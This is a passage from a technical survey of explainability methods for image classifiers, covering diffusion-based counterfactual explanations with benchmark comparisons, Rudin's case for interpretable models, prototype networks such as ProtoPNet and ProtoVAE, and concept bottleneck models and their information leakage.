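The second, robust classifier can influence the edited image too much. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE, 2023) applied the method to a classifier with random weights, whose gradients contain no information about the target class. The robust classifier still supplied meaningful directions through the cone projection. A convincing DVCE image is therefore weak evidence that the explained classifier has learned anything sensible.

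ACE, from the 2023 paper by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, starts with an adversarial attack. It passes the attacked photograph through a short cycle of noising and denoising before it reaches the classifier. The cycle removes faint pixel noise, so the attack can succeed only through changes that remain afterwards. ACE then compares the result with the original photograph, marks the region that changed most and restores the rest of the original.

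FastDiME, by Weng and colleagues, keeps DiME's guidance but replaces its nested denoising with Tweedie's formula. It also uses masks based on pixel differences to limit the edits.

Latent-diffusion methods add the noise to an autoencoder's code for the image, not to the image itself. The decoder must turn the clean estimate into an image before the classifier can score it. Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025), in *DocVCE*, explain classifiers of scanned documents this way, using a code with one sixteenth as many numbers as the image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes L-DVCE, a latent version of DVCE. Another latent method, LDCE, needs no robust classifier. Its diffusion model can predict the noise with or without a class label, and the difference between the two predictions points towards that class. LDCE discards the parts of the classifier's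 gradient that deviate from this direction by more than a set angle. Saifullah and colleagues set this angle at 45°.

Saifullah and colleagues also search explicitly for a smaller edit. They restore the original image to the counterfactual patch by patch, keeping each restoration if the classifier still predicts the counterfactual's class and its confidence stays within a set threshold. In one example, the diffusion model had turned a letter into a "memo" by changing its title, header and signature, but the new header alone was sufficient. For a ConvNeXt classifier on the RVL-CDIP document collection, this step cut the L1 distance by three quarters and left the flip rate at 98.6%, while average confidence fell from 99.8% to 93.5%. They designed the step for sparse pages and warn that it may work poorly on natural photographs.

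### LeapFactual and flow matching

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that learns a path between noise and data. Training draws random noise z₀ and the latent code z₁ of a real image, and picks a point between them:

z = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁

A network learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from z and t. Following its predictions forwards turns noise into a code, and following them backwards does the reverse.

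*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also gives this network the class that the classifier assigned to the image, so the noise end of the path does not have to store it. For a handwritten 4, travelling backwards with the label 4 removes what makes it a 4 and leaves the handwriting style. Travelling forwards with the label 9 then produces a 9 in the same handwriting. LeapFactual makes many small round trips and runs the classifier after each one, so the digit changes gradually.

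The method needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients, so a human annotator could replace the classifier. On Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with measured stroke shapes, 98.7% of the counterfactuals reached the target class of a small neural network, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the same autoencoder's latent space. For faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, as a stand-in for a human judge of smiles. Five round trips changed 70.6% of CLIP's classifications at an LPIPS distance of 0.149, and twenty changed 99.3% at 0.180.

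An optional final stage keeps editing the image past the classifier's boundary until it looks typical of the target class. Cao and colleagues tested this stage on a galaxy classifier trained on a fifth of the available data, which had an accuracy of 81.1%. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to the training set, labelled with their target class, lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, while adding those from the final stage raised it to 82.4%. The drop suggests that many ordinary counterfactuals did not really belong to the class the weak classifier gave them. Such images are poor training data, but someone inspecting the classifier would want to see these mistakes. The final stage hides them, and its images no longer show the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction.

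### Masks that follow the classifier

DiME may change the hair and background along with the mouth, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) introduces RCSB, a method that allows changes only inside a region chosen beforehand. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object in *MaskDiME* that a fixed region cannot adapt as an expression changes, and they recompute the region at every step.

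MaskDiME measures how strongly each pixel of the clean estimate affects the prediction loss. For smiles it keeps the top 5%, which is 819 pixels in an image of 128 by 128, and widens the region slightly. Guided denoising takes place only inside this mask M. Outside it, the method inserts the original photograph with the amount of noise that belongs to the current step:

x_{t−1} = M ∘ (guided step) + (1 − M) ∘ (noised original)

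MaskDiME uses a smaller mask to do the same for the clean estimate, which it obtains with Tweedie's formula. It runs over 30 times faster than DiME.

The low-compute estimate works badly without the mask. In a test on CelebA smiles, it changed only 55.2% of the classifier's answers, with an FID of 95.8. Multiplying the guidance by eight changed every answer but left visible artefacts, with an FID of 15.9. A fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.2, and the moving masks lowered it to 0.71.

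### FiRe and CLEAR

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits the image at a single noise level instead of denoising it gradually. It mixes the photograph with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40, then edits this noisy image up to 15 times. After each edit, a network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts the clean image in a single pass and the classifier evaluates it. FiRe stops as soon as the confidence in the target class reaches 85%. Because the edits accumulate in one noisy image, FiRe's mask for that image retains every region selected so far.

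FiRe makes 1,000 CelebA counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, or 0.38 seconds each, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. However, it first needs a Pixel Mean Flow model, which took 20.4 hours to train on four GPUs, while MaskDiME reuses existing weights. Counting only elapsed time, FiRe's faster editing makes up for the training time after roughly 100,000 counterfactuals.

Zeng and colleagues also tested FiRe on 512-by-512-pixel chest X-rays from CheXpert, which a DenseNet-121 classified by whether they showed a pacemaker. FiRe changed the classifier's answer for every image, and its FID was 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME.

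The same research group applied flow matching to latent codes. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, observe that the flow and the classifier can pull in opposite directions. The flow's velocity v leads towards a natural image, while the classifier's push u leads towards the target class. CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. It always keeps the perpendicular part. When the part along v points backwards, which means that the cosine of the angle between u and v is negative, CLEAR keeps only this share of it:

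1 − min( 1, −cos(u, v) / 0.5 )

CLEAR keeps 80% of the backward part at a cosine of −0.1 and none of it at −0.5 or below. In the experiments it kept between 83% and 89% overall, so most conflicts were mild. Adjusting the amount still made a difference on CelebA-HQ smiles, where CLEAR reached an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%. Keeping the whole backward part gave an FID of 4.47, and removing it entirely lowered the flip rate to 95.6%.

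CLEAR copies the original photograph back everywhere outside its final mask to undo the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. This makes the background identical to the original, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the mask is in the right place.

### Editing the embedding of a foundation model

A foundation model is a large network, such as CLIP, that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) keeps such a model frozen and trains a diffusion model to rebuild images from the frozen model's feature vectors. The method, DiDAE, uses a formula to compute the edit to a feature vector z instead of searching for it.

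DiDAE first approximates the classifier by a linear score w · z. It also has a list of directions v_k in the feature space, which it finds either from attribute labels or, without labels, as the directions in which the features vary most. For each direction it computes

z′ = z − 2 · (w · z) / (w · v_k) · v_k

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w · z′ = −w · z. If the linear model has two classes, 95% confidence in one becomes 95% confidence in the other. The diffusion model then decodes z′, together with a noise code that preserves details such as the background. Each direction produces a separate counterfactual, so a viewer can examine hair colour and makeup separately.

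The formula gives a step twice as long as needed to reach the boundary, so the change is not the smallest possible. The step also becomes very large when the classifier barely uses a direction, because w · v_k is then close to zero. The counterfactual explains the linear approximation of the classifier, unless the classifier is itself a linear layer on top of the foundation model and needs no approximation.

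On CelebA, DiDAE makes about 12 counterfactuals per second on an A100 graphics processor. Bender and Morik measured 1.25 per second for FastDiME and about one every 100 seconds for DiME and ACE.

They also counted how often a counterfactual changed both the classifier's prediction and that of a second network trained to imitate it. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise blond hair from data in which hair colour and gender almost always went together. DiDAE succeeded for 42.0% of the images, ACE for 26.5%, DiME for 20.0% and FastDiME for 12.0%. SCE, the method of *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, reached 92.0% but needed about 50 seconds per image. For a linear classifier on top of CLIP features, DiDAE reached 49.0%, while ACE, DiME and FastDiME reached at most 11.5%. These figures are far below the usual flip rates, which include adversarial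 successes.

### Results on shared benchmarks

Most of these methods have been evaluated with the ACE paper's protocol. The table gives the flip rate in percent, the FID (lower is better) and the similarity to the original image (higher is better). The CelebA and CelebA-HQ columns cover the smile attribute, with DenseNet-121 classifiers. In the ImageNet columns, the edits have to switch a ResNet-50's prediction between "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) and "zebra". Similarity compares the feature vectors that a separate network produces for the original and edited images, with one network for faces and another for ImageNet.

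| Method | CelebA flips | CelebA FID | CelebA similarity | CelebA-HQ flips | CelebA-HQ FID | CelebA-HQ similarity | ImageNet flips | ImageNet FID | ImageNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2 | 3.17 | 0.73 | 97.0 | 18.1 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 222.9 | 0.19 |
| DVCE | – | – | – | – | – | – | 57.8 | 33.1 | 0.62 |
| ACE (L1) | 97.6 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 95.0 | 3.21 | 0.89 | 47.0 | 84.5 | 0.92 |
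| FastDiME | 99.0 | 4.18 | 0.76 | – | – | – | 14.0 | 96.5 | 0.22 |
| LDCE (text version) | – | – | – | – | 13.6 | 0.76 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 0.71 |
| RCSB | 99.8 | 2.98 | 0.91 | 98.9 | 3.04 | 0.93 | 94.7 | 8.0 | 0.88 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 99.4 | 2.51 | 0.94 | 99.7 | 32.5 | 0.94 |
| FiRe | 100.0 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 99.9 | 1.98 | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| CLEAR | – | – | – | 99.6 | 2.18 | 0.94 | 99.9 | 24.3 | 0.96 |

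Guo and colleagues took the older figures from earlier papers. The ImageNet results for DiME, FastDiME and DVCE come from the RCSB paper, so they reflect a competing team's runs of these methods. One group at the Technical University of Denmark developed MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR. Differences as small as 0.71 versus 0.69 mean little. LeapFactual and DiDAE are missing because their experiments used other classifiers and measures.

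Methods with masks copy especially many pixels, which biases the FID, so the gains in realism are smaller than the FID column suggests. On CelebA-HQ smiles, the FID falls by 88% from DiME to CLEAR, but the corrected sFID falls by only 37%, from 27.7 to 17.4. The methods differ more clearly on ImageNet, because turning a horse into a zebra requires changes over the whole animal. DiME and FastDiME almost always fail there.

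Many comparisons also rate a method higher if it changes fewer facial attributes. Jeanneret and colleagues doubt this criterion, because a classifier may use several correlated attributes, and a good explanation would then change all of them. They proposed comparing the changes with the correlations in the dataset's labels and adding up the differences. On CelebA smiles, FiRe changes 1.71 attributes on average and DiME 3.72, but DiME is slightly better by the proposed measure, with 2.30 against 2.59. This measure is also imperfect, because a classifier may not have learned every correlation in its data.

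Times per image are even harder to compare. Bender and Morik processed as many images at once as fit in an A100's memory, while the FiRe test processed five at a time. In a test on a different processor, with three images at a time, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME on CelebA-HQ. These ratios are more reliable than a ranking based on times from different papers.

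### Noise level, guidance strength and mask size

More noise lets the method change the image more. FiRe and CLEAR both use 40% noise by default, and their results on CelebA-HQ smiles agree closely, although one works on pixels and the other on latent codes. With 20% noise, the flip rate fell to 87.3% for FiRe and 86.4% for CLEAR. With 60%, both reached 99.9%, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 8.14 for FiRe and from 2.18 to 5.42 for CLEAR.

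However, reducing the noise to 20% increased the average number of attributes changed in FiRe's counterfactuals from 1.22 at the default to 3.16, although Zeng and colleagues describe that noise level as preserving the input. This may be because difficult images go through more rounds of editing when each round can achieve less.

Stronger guidance also helps only up to a point. When Zeng and colleagues raised CLEAR's maximum guidance from 4 to 8, the flip rate rose from 93.5% to 99.6% without reducing realism. Raising it to 12 increased the flip rate by another 0.1 points, while the number of changed attributes grew from 1.30 to 3.40. Giving the distance term more weight has the opposite effect. In the document experiments by Saifullah and colleagues, the flip rate dropped severely when this term had 40% of the total weight instead of 30%, and the images were much further from the originals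 when it had only 20%.

When a method stops also matters. Without its early stop, FiRe had the same flip rate but an FID of 3.47 instead of 1.98. Its threshold of 85% is still well past the decision boundary, so some of the visible change is more than is needed to change the classifier's answer.

A mask that is too small can block the necessary edit. CLEAR's flip rate was 88.0% with a mask seeded from 3% of the pixels and 99.6% with 5%. Using 8% produced no further flips but changed more attributes. The best size depends on the task, and CLEAR uses 5% for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. The user therefore has to decide how much of the image may change before learning what the classifier responds to.

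The masks also come from gradients or heatmaps, so they can miss the same things as a heatmap. FiRe and CLEAR keep only the largest connected patch. If a smile classifier responded to red colour on both cheeks, as the one examined with ACE apparently did, such a mask might allow changes to only one cheek. The edited image could still flip the label and score well on closeness, while showing only half of what the classifier uses.

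## Building the explanation into the classifier: prototypes and concepts

An explanation that relies on a mask, a generator or a search can leave out part of what the classifier responds to. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should accept this risk where a mistake can take away someone's liberty or harm their health, and that developers should instead build models that people can understand directly.

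Rudin's argument is aimed at a common kind of explanation, in which a second, simpler model imitates the black box. If the imitation matched the black box's calculation everywhere, it would be the same model, and the original would be unnecessary. If the original is still needed, the imitation must differ from it somewhere, which is why Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong." If an imitation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is.

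A model that imitates a black box can match most of its predictions and still give a wrong account of how it works. Suppose that a black box uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin describes, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. A judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the black box uses race. Heatmaps leave out too much. In one example, the heatmap of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one for a flute.

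In a self-explainable model, the explanation is the calculation itself, so the two cannot differ. Rudin also argues that such models need not be less accurate than black boxes, and suggests that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### Whether the argument applies to counterfactuals

Counterfactual methods such as REVISE and MaskDiME run the classifier itself on the altered photograph. The statement "the classifier labels this image 'not smiling'" is therefore exactly true, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the run. The argument about imitations does not affect that statement, but it does apply to DiDAE's edits, which come from a linear approximation of the classifier. One can still check each result on the classifier itself.

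However, this exact statement covers only two images, and viewers usually want to know which change mattered and whether it would matter on another face. When Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that their classifier relied on high cheekbones, they had formed a simple mental model of it. Rudin's argument applies fully to that model, so they had to test it on a real person.

Rudin raises other objections to counterfactuals, mostly about loans. A counterfactual describes a change that is sufficient to alter the decision but not necessary. A rejected applicant might qualify by reducing their debt by $5,000 and saving more, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The more useful counterfactual is the one that is easier for that applicant to achieve, but the lender doesn't know which one that is, and it may change as the applicant tries. This matters less for photographs, because the people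 in them are rarely trying to get a different label. But one counterfactual for an image still shows only some of what the classifier depends on.

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) adds that a counterfactual can be faithful to the classifier but unsupported by the data. It calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. Without such a path, the counterfactual lies in an isolated region where no training example supports the classifier's prediction. The paper finds that post-hoc methods risk producing these unjustified counterfactuals, but leaves high-dimensional data such as images to later work.

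*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin that an approximate explanation can still be valuable if its users know where it holds and test the predictions that follow from it. It points out that scientific models also idealise, and that an interpretable model itself simplifies the world. But an interpretable bird classifier simplifies the facts about birds, while an imitation of a classifier simplifies the classifier. A patient who asks why a scan received a certain label is asking about the classifier, so an interpretable model has the advantage there. The reply is more convincing for research, where there is time for tests like the one with red makeup on the cheeks.

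### ProtoPNet

Rudin's example of an interpretable image classifier is ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which she helped develop. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *This Looks Like That*. The network identifies 200 bird species, and its explanations resemble those of a birdwatcher who points to a bird's head and says it looks like the head of a certain species.

As in the region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues, convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, here with 128 to 512 numbers each. An ordinary classifier would combine all the cells into class scores. ProtoPNet first compares each cell with its prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. There are ten per species, or 2,000 in total. For each prototype p, the network finds the most similar cell z and computes

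similarity(p) = max over z:  ln( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

The small number ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a squared distance of 1.

A linear layer then turns the similarities into one score per species. In the first stage of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clay-coloured sparrow whose photograph has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. If the network had only these two prototypes, the scores would be

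clay-coloured sparrow: 1 × 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: 1 × 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

The difference is 3.76, which gives a confidence of 98% in the clay-coloured sparrow. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it does not look like that one". If the negative weights were exactly zero, the scores would be 3.954 and 1.447, and the confidence would be 92%. In the full network, all ten prototypes of a species add to its score, and anyone can check the sum by hand. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarities included 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing.

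Training also has to make the prototypes meaningful. Besides penalising wrong labels, it rewards the network when each photograph has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own species and when all its cells are far from the prototypes of other species. At this point, a prototype is still only a list of numbers, with no picture attached. The network therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training photograph of the same species:

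p ← the z closest to p, among all cells of that species' training photographs

After this step, called projection, the prototype is identical to the vector of a real image patch, so the network can show that patch. An earlier prototype network drew its prototypes with a decoder, which failed to produce realistic images from natural photographs.

Moving the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. The required lead is

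2m · ln( (1 + δ)(2 − δ) )

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. The product in the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead has to exceed 13.9 points. The guarantee therefore covers only clear-cut predictions, although training adjusts the last layer after projection and can repair some of the damage.

ProtoPNet's sum is exact, but the picture showing where each prototype matched is not part of the calculation. To make it, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. The enlarged map is a heatmap and has the usual weaknesses of one. Because the convolutional layers overlap, the numbers in a cell can depend on pixels outside the rectangle. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reports criticism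 of this way of locating matches and a proposal to replace it with other saliency methods.

### Similarity that people do not see

ProtoPNet's explanations take the form "this looks like that", which helps only if the two patches look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments on bird photographs to test whether patches the model treats as similar look alike to people, and whether the model treats patches that look alike to people as similar.

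In one, they added faint noise to photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. They designed the noise to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. In one example, the prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than it had previously had with the head. The predicted species stayed the same, which shows that noise can corrupt the explanation without changing the prediction. With a ResNet-18 encoder, the attack succeeded for at least one of the five leading prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs.

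In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the species at random and saved all their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. People barely notice the difference. After training on the mixed set, ProtoPNet with ResNet-18 classified 80.2% of the test photographs correctly when those of the same species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. Similarities that were high for a compressed photograph were much lower for the original. The network had learned to use compression as a sign of the species, yet its explanations still highlighted heads and wings.

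This weakens one of Rudin's arguments. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that used the word "portable" printed on some images, and argues that an interpretable model or even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. A prototype could show the printed word because it occupies one place, but compression affects the whole image, and a patch from a compressed photograph looks like any other patch.

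Countermeasures help but have drawbacks. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to resist adversarial noise, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 34.0%, but the network's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3%. Randomly compressing training photographs of all species made the similarities much steadier and brought accuracy on the original photographs to 76.3%, but this remedy works only for developers who already suspect compression. Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototypes but call for caution, adding that a flawed explanation is easy to spot on a bird but much harder on a medical scan. Developers have already applied such networks to brain scans and chest X-rays, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*.

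The mismatch also occurs without noise or compression. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, shows an example from ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. The scores don't show whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. Some later networks show several patches per prototype so that viewers can work out what the patches have in common, and one separates colour from other visual features. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses an additional, post-hoc method to explain ProtoPNet's finished prototypes, even though ProtoPNet is a self-explainable classifier.

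Elhadri and colleagues also report that prototypes can represent the background, and that networks with a fixed number of prototypes per class learn many duplicates. An advantage over a black box is that people can inspect the prototypes and remove the misleading ones, but this is difficult when a single prototype mixes several features. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that prototype networks are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods.

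### Prototypes that a decoder can draw

Projection ties every prototype to one training image, which may be unusual or uninformative. In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) found that ProtoPNet's prototypes sometimes collapsed. In a set of simple sketches, all ten prototypes of the class "lion" came from two training images, and the three prototypes most similar to a sketch of an apple were all lion prototypes.

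ProtoVAE uses a variational autoencoder, so its decoder can turn prototypes into images and it does not need projection. The encoder turns the whole input image into a code z, and the model computes the similarity between z and each prototype φ with ProtoPNet's formula. A linear layer then turns these similarities into class scores. The model uses five prototypes per class for MNIST and ten for more varied datasets. Each prototype can lie anywhere in the latent space, so it can represent the typical member of a group instead of one particular image.

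The training objective adds three parts. One penalises wrong labels. Another is a version of the usual autoencoder objective:

reconstruction error + Σ_j a_j · KL( q(z|x) ‖ N(φ_j, I) )

Each prototype φ_j has its own bell curve, rather than all codes sharing one reference distribution, and the sum covers only the prototypes of the image's true class. The weight a_j is that prototype's share of the total similarity, so an image is drawn mainly to the prototypes it already resembles. The remaining part subtracts the class average from each of the class's prototypes and pushes the resulting vectors to be perpendicular to one another. Without it, the prototypes could all settle at the centre of the class.

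The decoded prototypes for the digit 2 in MNIST included some with a flat bottom line and some with a rounded one. Those for sandals in FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, included both heels and flats. The prototypes were blurry, especially for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. On faces from CelebA, the background was blurry but hair and skin colour were clear. Gautam and colleagues interpret the blur as a sign that a prototype represents the average of a group, but they acknowledge that image quality also depends on the decoder.

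They also compared the heatmaps that show which pixels made an image similar to a prototype. If a heatmap is accurate, hiding the half of the pixels it ranks lowest should hardly affect the similarity. On MNIST, this lowered the similarity by 0.4% for ProtoVAE and 3.4% for ProtoPNet. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the similarity by 6.6% for ProtoVAE and 11.6% for ProtoPNet. ProtoVAE gets its heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc technique that traces a score back through the network to the pixels, so the comparison tests two ways of making heatmaps as well as two classifiers. It also puts ProtoPNet at a disadvantage, because ProtoPNet was designed for parts of large photographs.

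*ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in ProtoVAE's objective. When a code moves closer to a prototype, the divergence shrinks but its weight a_j grows, so the two effects work against each other. The paper also found that ProtoVAE's prototypes gathered in small areas of the latent space and left much of the data unrepresented.

Their model, ProtoGMVAE, describes the whole dataset as a mixture of K bell curves, and the centre of each curve is a prototype. The encoder outputs the probability q(k|x) that image x belongs to component k, and a linear layer computes the class scores from these probabilities:

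score(c) = Σ_k w_ck · q(k|x)

If an image belongs to one component with 80% probability and to another with 20%, its score for a class is 0.8 times the first component's weight for that class plus 0.2 times the second's. No prototype belongs to a class in advance. On FashionMNIST, the model used only 6 of its 100 prototypes for trousers, which all look similar, leaving more for varied items such as dresses.

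Blanchard and colleagues then trained both models to separate odd from even digits, with 20 prototypes and very unequal numbers of each digit. ProtoGMVAE's prototypes included every digit, while most of ProtoVAE's were abstract shapes. A few of ProtoVAE's prototypes were the nearest ones for almost all the test images. On FashionMNIST, the average squared pixel difference between an image and its closest prototype was 0.0023 for ProtoGMVAE and 0.0076 for ProtoVAE. This measure usually favours blurry images, so ProtoVAE's blur cannot explain its worse result. ProtoGMVAE was slightly less accurate.

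ProtoGMVAE is also somewhat less transparent than ProtoVAE. ProtoVAE computes each similarity from the distance between two vectors, and anyone who has the vectors can repeat the calculation. In ProtoGMVAE, a branch of the encoder outputs the probabilities directly. Training links them to the prototypes that the decoder produces, but no step of the prediction compares the image with a prototype. Blanchard and colleagues prefer this design because nobody has justified the similarity formula, and because images that look alike can belong to different classes. The linear layer is easy to inspect in both models, but in ProtoGMVAE more of the computation happens before that layer.

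### Concept bottleneck models

Prototypes leave it to the viewer to work out what two images have in common. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by using features that people have named beforehand. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction in two stages:

ŷ = f( g(x) )

Here g predicts the concepts and f predicts the class. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and ŷ was the severity of arthritis. For birds, the concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and ŷ was one of 200 species. Converting an existing network requires little new design. One resizes a layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to predict its concept. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training images.

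Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two stages. In an independent model, f learns from the true concept labels. In a sequential model, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions, errors included. A joint model trains both together and minimises

loss( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σ_j loss( g_j(x), c_j )

where y is the true class and c_j the true value of concept j. A large λ makes the concepts accurate, and as λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts at all.

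Suppose a smile classifier has three concepts. It predicts "mouth corners raised" with a probability of 0.9, "teeth visible" with 0.8 and "eyes narrowed" with 0.3. If f uses the weights 4, 2 and 1 and the constant −3, the difference between the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling" is

4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 − 3 = 2.5

which gives a confidence of 92% in "smiling". A viewer who sees that the corners of the mouth are not raised can set the first concept to zero. The difference falls to −1.1, the confidence drops to 25%, and the label changes.

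A correction like this is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when they corrected all ten, as one would expect, since its second stage had learned from true concepts. But corrections slightly worsened the predictions of a joint model with λ = 0.01, whose concept layer did not quite represent the concepts it was labelled with.

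Koh and colleagues also tried to read concepts from an ordinary bird classifier after it was trained. They used a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concepts from the classifier's internal features. The probe got about 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, a user could not change the classifier's prediction by correcting a concept, because the classifier does not use the probe's output. This supports Rudin's view that an explanation is more useful when it is part of the model's calculation.

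The bird results are probably optimistic. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the attributes most common in its species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", even when its wings were hidden. To predict a hidden wing's colour, g has to infer it from other parts of the bird, perhaps by recognising the species first. It would then be predicting the concept from the class, although the explanation presents the concept as the reason for the class.

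### Information that leaks through the concepts

In sequential and joint classifiers, f receives real numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, so information other than the concepts can pass through the bottleneck to the second stage. A unit for "mouth open" might output 2.0 for an open mouth on a face with makeup and 2.5 for one without. Both values mean "open", so the concept prediction is correct, but f can also use the difference to detect makeup. A user who changes the unit to "closed" therefore changes the information about makeup as well. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) is an early critique of this leakage and acknowledges that its results depend strongly on λ.

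Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective, which requires each unit to contain everything about its concept but does not prevent it from containing other information. To measure leakage, they left some known features out of the list of concepts and estimated how much of the uncertainty about these features the concept layer could remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal.

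They also propose a remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model. For a yes-or-no concept, it sets a target value of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalises each unit's squared distance from its target. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit. In the makeup example, the penalty would pull both units towards 3, and the noise would hide most of the remaining difference. The weight γ determines how strongly training enforces the targets. The table shows the results with a high γ. Leakage is the percentage of uncertainty removed, and lower is better.

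| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, minimal bottleneck | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, minimal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
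| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The strongest evidence for the criticism comes from the two datasets of simple objects. The task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that provide little information about it, and a model restricted to those concepts was right only 25% to 30% of the time. The standard concept bottleneck was almost always right, so most of its success must have come from information not captured by its concepts. Its explanation would still have listed only the concepts. The standard bottleneck even retained some information about features irrelevant to the task.

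Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy is not a defect, because it shows that the model relies less on unnamed information. Their argument is convincing for the simple objects but less so for CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 3.3 points and leakage by only 0.9. They acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult when images vary a lot. The standard bottleneck already leaked little on birds and animals, so leakage is a much smaller problem for some tasks than for others.

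The remedy also made corrections more reliable. With standard bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, because each correction also overwrote the hidden information that f relied on. Minimal bottlenecks improved as more concepts were corrected, and with a low or medium γ they gave the best results overall. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little information, the methods performed almost equally well.

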